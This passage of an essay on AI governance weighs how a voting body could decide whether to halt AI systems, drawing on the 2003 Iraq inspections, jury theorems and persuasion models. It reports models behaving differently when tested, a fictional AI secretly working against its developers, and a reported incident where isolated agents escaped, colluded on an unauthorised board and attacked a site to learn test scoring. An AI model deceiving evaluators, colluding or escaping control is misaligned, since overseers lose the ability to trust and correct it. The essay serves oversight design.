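The United Nations' *US Secretary of State Powell Presents Evidence of Iraq's Failure to Disarm* (2003) records that several members responded to the speech by asking for more time for inspections. The United States and its allies then sought the Council's explicit authorisation for war, but most members opposed it and the allies gave up before a vote. On 16 March the American government advised the IAEA to withdraw its inspectors. Blix's *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003) says that UN staff left on 18 March and the war began the next day.

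The Council therefore never endorsed the false claims, and its inspectors deserve some of the credit. Without them, governments that doubted Powell would have had little evidence to counter his photographs. But several of those governments also had political reasons to oppose the war, so the episode does not prove that members vote on evidence when they have it. The United States invaded anyway, claiming that earlier resolutions gave it enough authority.

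The Council has no inspectors for AI, so when company heads briefed it in September 2026, its members could not check what they heard.

### Fifteen votes or one

The usual argument for letting many members vote is that their mistakes cancel out. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 when this works. Suppose that 15 members must decide whether a system is dangerous, and each judges correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The majority is right when at least 8 members are:

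P(majority right) = Σ C(15, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 8 to 15, ≈ 0.95

C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of 15. The group is right 95% of the time, although each member alone is right only 70% of the time.

The result depends on members judging independently. If all 15 follow a single briefing that is right 70% of the time, the vote is also right 70% of the time. A similar problem arises when only some members follow the briefing. The table shows this case, assuming the rest still judge independently.

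| Members who follow the briefing | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 7 | 72% |
| 8 or more | 70% |

Once eight members rely on the briefing, the other seven cannot change the result, however well they judge. Adding members makes a body more representative, but not more accurate if the new members read the same briefing. Inviting regional experts, as the Call for Control suggests, could help more than adding votes, provided the experts don't all use the developer's data.

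The theorem also implies that a majority is less reliable than a single member when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If a misleading briefing lowers each member's chance of being right to 40%, and they otherwise judge independently, the majority is right only 21% of the time.

A higher voting threshold does not solve this, because it makes unnecessary halts less common but missed halts more common. Fifteen independent members who needed a two-thirds vote to order a halt would do so in only 72% of the cases that required one, and would order an unnecessary halt less than 1% of the time. With a simple majority, each kind of mistake would happen about 5% of the time.

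### A developer that designs the test

Condorcet assumed that members' information was imperfect, but a developer can also choose what members find out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how far someone can influence a decision without lying, just by choosing what to investigate. Its example is a prosecutor who chooses the investigation and must report whatever it finds. The same mathematics applies to a developer who chooses how to test an AI system and must report the results.

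Suppose a system has a 30% chance of being safe, and members will let it continue only if a report raises that chance to at least 50%. Without a report, they halt it. With a perfect test, they would let it continue only when it is safe, which is 30% of the time.

The developer can do better with a less demanding test. It designs one that every safe system passes and that dangerous systems pass with probability 3/7, or about 43%. Safe systems that pass then make up 30% of all cases, and dangerous systems that pass make up another 30% (0.7 × 3/7). A pass therefore means a 50% chance of safety, just enough to win the vote:

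P(safe | pass) = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

The members let the system continue 60% of the time, although it is safe only 30% of the time. In half of the cases where they let it continue, the system is dangerous, even though nobody lied to the members and they understood the test perfectly.

In general, if members require at least a probability *s* that the system is safe, and *s* is above 0.3, the developer can secure a vote to continue with probability 0.3 ÷ *s*.

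| Standard for continuing | System continues | Dangerous system continues |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 30% | 0% |
| At least 50% likely to be safe | 60% | 30% |
| At least 90% likely to be safe | 33% | About 3% |

In this example, raising the standard to 90% removes about nine tenths of the wrongful continuations without halting any safe systems. In practice it would halt some, because tests can fail safe systems as well as pass dangerous ones. If a test were wrong 10% of the time for both safe and dangerous systems, a pass would raise the probability of safety to only 79%, so no system could meet the 90% standard until someone built a better test.

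The model assumes that everyone agrees on the starting probability of 0.3. It also assumes that the developer commits to the test before knowing the result and cannot hide the result, and that members know exactly how the test works, draw the correct conclusion and all apply the same standard. A real developer would often know more than the model assumes, and real members would know less, so the 60% is not an upper limit on how often a developer could mislead a committee. But a real developer may also be unable to design a test so precisely, and concern for its reputation may restrain it.

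Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even an honest developer's results may understate the danger.

### Members with different standards and fears

Changing the required majority matters only when members apply different standards. If they all apply the same one, a public report convinces either all of them or none. Suppose eight of 15 members would let the system continue if it were 50% likely to be safe, and the other seven require 90%. If continuing needs a simple majority, the developer can ignore the seven strict members and win 60% of the time. If it needs 10 votes, the developer must meet the 90% standard to convince at least two strict members, and its success rate falls to 33%.

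Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, study a harder case, where voters disagree about more than how cautious to be. They show that under any voting rule that doesn't require unanimity, someone who controls a public test can design it so that different results persuade different coalitions.

In a small example of this, three members vote on whether to halt an AI system. One fears it will help with biological weapons, the second fears cyberattacks, and the third fears losing control of it. They know that the system poses exactly one of these dangers and that each is equally likely. Each member will accept up to a 25% chance of the danger they fear. With no report, that chance is one in three, so all three vote to halt.

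The developer now offers an accurate test that identifies which danger the system poses. Whatever the test finds, two members learn that the system lacks the danger they fear, and they vote to continue. The system continues every time, even though it is always dangerous and all three members would have voted to stop it without the test.

The trick fails under unanimity because the three probabilities must add up to 100%, so no report can bring all of them down to 25%. Alonso and Câmara find that the test can leave most voters worse off under simple majority rule. They also give conditions in which most voters would prefer a supermajority or unanimity rule because it forces the person who controls the test to provide better information.

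This is a good argument for requiring a large majority to continue, but not for requiring one to halt. If halting required a large majority, the developer could concentrate on the members easiest to convince. The model also leaves out the bargaining power that a unanimity rule gives a single member.

### Advice written by AI

Delegates to an AI body will probably use AI to summarise the papers, as other busy officials do. The summary might come from the model under review or from another system belonging to its developer.

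*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford University, compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are the stronger evidence because people had to give up money, not just agree with an argument. But neither task resembles a vote by a diplomat who has instructions from a government and time to consult experts.

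An earlier study by an overlapping group helps explain the effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with information. The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. That is worrying for a technical committee, whose members might take a dense, factual answer as a sign of quality.

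An AI adviser can sway people even when persuasion is not its purpose. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to form opinions on obscure political topics and to divide a city budget among four services. Participants discussed their choices with a chatbot that had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or neither. Those with a slanted chatbot moved towards its position, even when that position conflicted with their party's. People who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less, though the relationship was weak.

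The budget task is the closest of these experiments to committee work, since participants proposed an allocation, took advice and then revised it. But they worked alone, had nothing at stake, and talked to the chatbot only briefly. A delegate who had negotiated over AI for years would probably be harder to persuade. Members would also discuss the advice with one another, which could expose a slant unless they had all used the same system.

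People may not notice that AI advice has influenced them. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) gave 767 Americans advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice shifted their judgments even when they knew a chatbot had written it, yet 80% said they would have given the same answer without it. Telling delegates that AI wrote a summary is still worth doing, but it would not protect them much.

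Writing with a slanted assistant can have a similar effect. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant suggested text favouring one side argued that side more often, and their opinions shifted towards it in a survey afterwards. An official who drafts a national position with such an assistant could be influenced before the meeting begins, though a question about social media is much less specialised than one about a model's test results.

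*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is fiction written as a forecast, so it illustrates how this might end but is not evidence. Researchers at an invented American company suspect that their best system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. Their evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, and with China catching up, a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

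The story splits into two endings at the committee's decision. In one, the committee keeps Agent-4 running after quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor, which wins officials' trust and becomes their adviser. In the other, the committee slows down and brings in outside researchers. The committee has the same evidence in both when it decides, so the outcome depends on how members treat their uncertainty. The first ending also shows a problem with relying on repeated votes. If the system under review becomes the committee's adviser, a later vote may be less independent than the first.

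### Evaluators inside the laboratories

One remedy is to embed third-party evaluators in AI companies, where the evidence first appears. Dario Amodei proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed Anthropic to doing it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

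An embedded evaluator could see failed tests, incidents during training and a company's internal use of a model, none of which normally appears in a polished report. The evaluator's presence would also make it harder for a company to choose its test after seeing which results look best.

But the companies have invited these evaluators and could limit what they see. The "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with a company, which a METR staff member described to California's senators, would probably be stronger for evaluators who spend years inside one. Rotating evaluators regularly and paying them from a common fund would reduce this pressure. Letting them send their reports, including their reservations, straight to a body's members would be even more important. If the company or the secretariat could summarise the reports first, the doubts might be left out, as they were in the CIA's memo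 about Curveball.

The host state may also restrict what members can see. A report that describes how to make a model carry out cyberattacks would be valuable to hostile governments, so the United States might forbid evaluators to share it with an international body. Members could receive a version without the instructions, but they would have to trust whoever edited it.

### Outside investigations

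An investigation after an incident can establish what happened, but it comes too late to stop it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test's scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

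These findings would matter in a vote on whether OpenAI could resume testing. Fixing the software the agents escaped through would not have stopped them from communicating with one another, so a committee that knew only about the escape might have accepted too narrow a remedy.

METR published its findings on 26 August, 44 days after Hugging Face cut off the agents. That is quick for an investigation, but an emergency halt would have to start long before such an investigation finished. METR also had to rely on records from OpenAI's systems, because the agents had been running there. A body that wanted to run a similar investigation would need a rule requiring companies to preserve such records and hand them over.

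### Rival briefings

A second briefing helps if its author wants a different outcome. In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Gentzkow and Kamenica extend their model to several people who each choose what to investigate. They find that more competition does not reduce the information revealed, and tends to increase it. In the earlier example, a rival who wanted a shutdown could run a further test on the systems that had passed. An accurate test would expose the dangerous half, so only the safe systems, 30% of the total, would continue.

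This requires a rival with equal access to the system, and even rivals may not have opposing interests. Two developers might criticise each other's models, but neither would want a precedent for halting models in general. A body could instead appoint one team to argue for a halt and another to argue for continuing. Both would need the same data and enough money to run their own tests.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) offers some experimental support for this. People were asked questions about stories they could not read, while two AI systems that had read the story argued for different answers. The people judging these debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple baseline without a debate. However, the questions had definite answers, and the debaters could support their claims with quotations that a program checked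 against the story. A committee deciding whether an AI system is dangerous would have no answer key, and a skilled advocate for either side could mislead it.

Iraq shows the same strength and weakness. The inspectors could challenge Powell because they had examined the sites, the tubes and the uranium documents, but they could say less about Curveball, whom they could not interview.

### Access to raw results

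Members also need to know how many tests a developer ran. Suppose every safe system passes a certain test and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. If a system had a 30% probability of being safe before the test, one pass raises it to 68%, enough to meet a 50% standard.

Now suppose the developer runs five independent versions of the test and reports only the best result. A dangerous system has a 67% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.8⁵), so the reported pass raises the probability of safety only to 39%. Members who didn't know about the other four tests would let the system continue by mistake.

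A public register of planned tests would prevent much of this. Developers would have to register each test before running it, then publish or hand over every result. Reviewers could compare the full test records with the developer's summary, as the IAEA compared the uranium documents with genuine ones. Reviewers would also need permission to run new tests, since complete records of badly chosen tests are not much use.

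Raw results are of little use to a country with nobody who can interpret them. The records could run to millions of pages, and the members least able to read them would be tempted to hand the job to an AI system. A shared technical staff could read them for all 15 members, but if they all relied on that staff, their votes would again rest on a single briefing. Two or three regional teams would help if they reached their conclusions separately before comparing them.

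### Who has to prove safety

The last remedy is to make the developer prove that its system is safe. In the persuasion model, this has the largest effect. Suppose members could halt the system only if a report made danger at least 90% likely. Danger is 70% likely at the start, so the developer could keep the system running by providing no report, and a dangerous system would continue in 70% of cases. If the developer instead had to show that safety was 90% likely, that figure would fall to about 3%.

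A duty to prove safety also gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests. This is useful because the developer knows the system best and could otherwise gain by staying ignorant of its risks.

Iraq shows how such a duty can fail. Powell reminded the Council that it had placed the burden on Iraq, not on the inspectors. Iraq said it had destroyed anthrax and ingredients for the nerve agent VX years earlier by pouring them into the ground, and Blix's experts doubted that anyone could still measure the quantities. After the invasion, American-led investigators found no significant stockpiles. The Council had good reason to demand proof because Iraq had lied about its weapons for years, but by 2003 Iraq could probably no longer provide some of that proof.

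No developer can prove that a model would never do harm. A body that demanded such proof would halt every system, and members who wanted a halt for commercial reasons could always call the proof inadequate. The duty would work only if the body specified beforehand which tests a developer had to pass, who would run them and how sure its members had to be that the system was safe. It could then tighten the requirements for the next system while leaving those for the system under review unchanged, unless new evidence of danger appeared.
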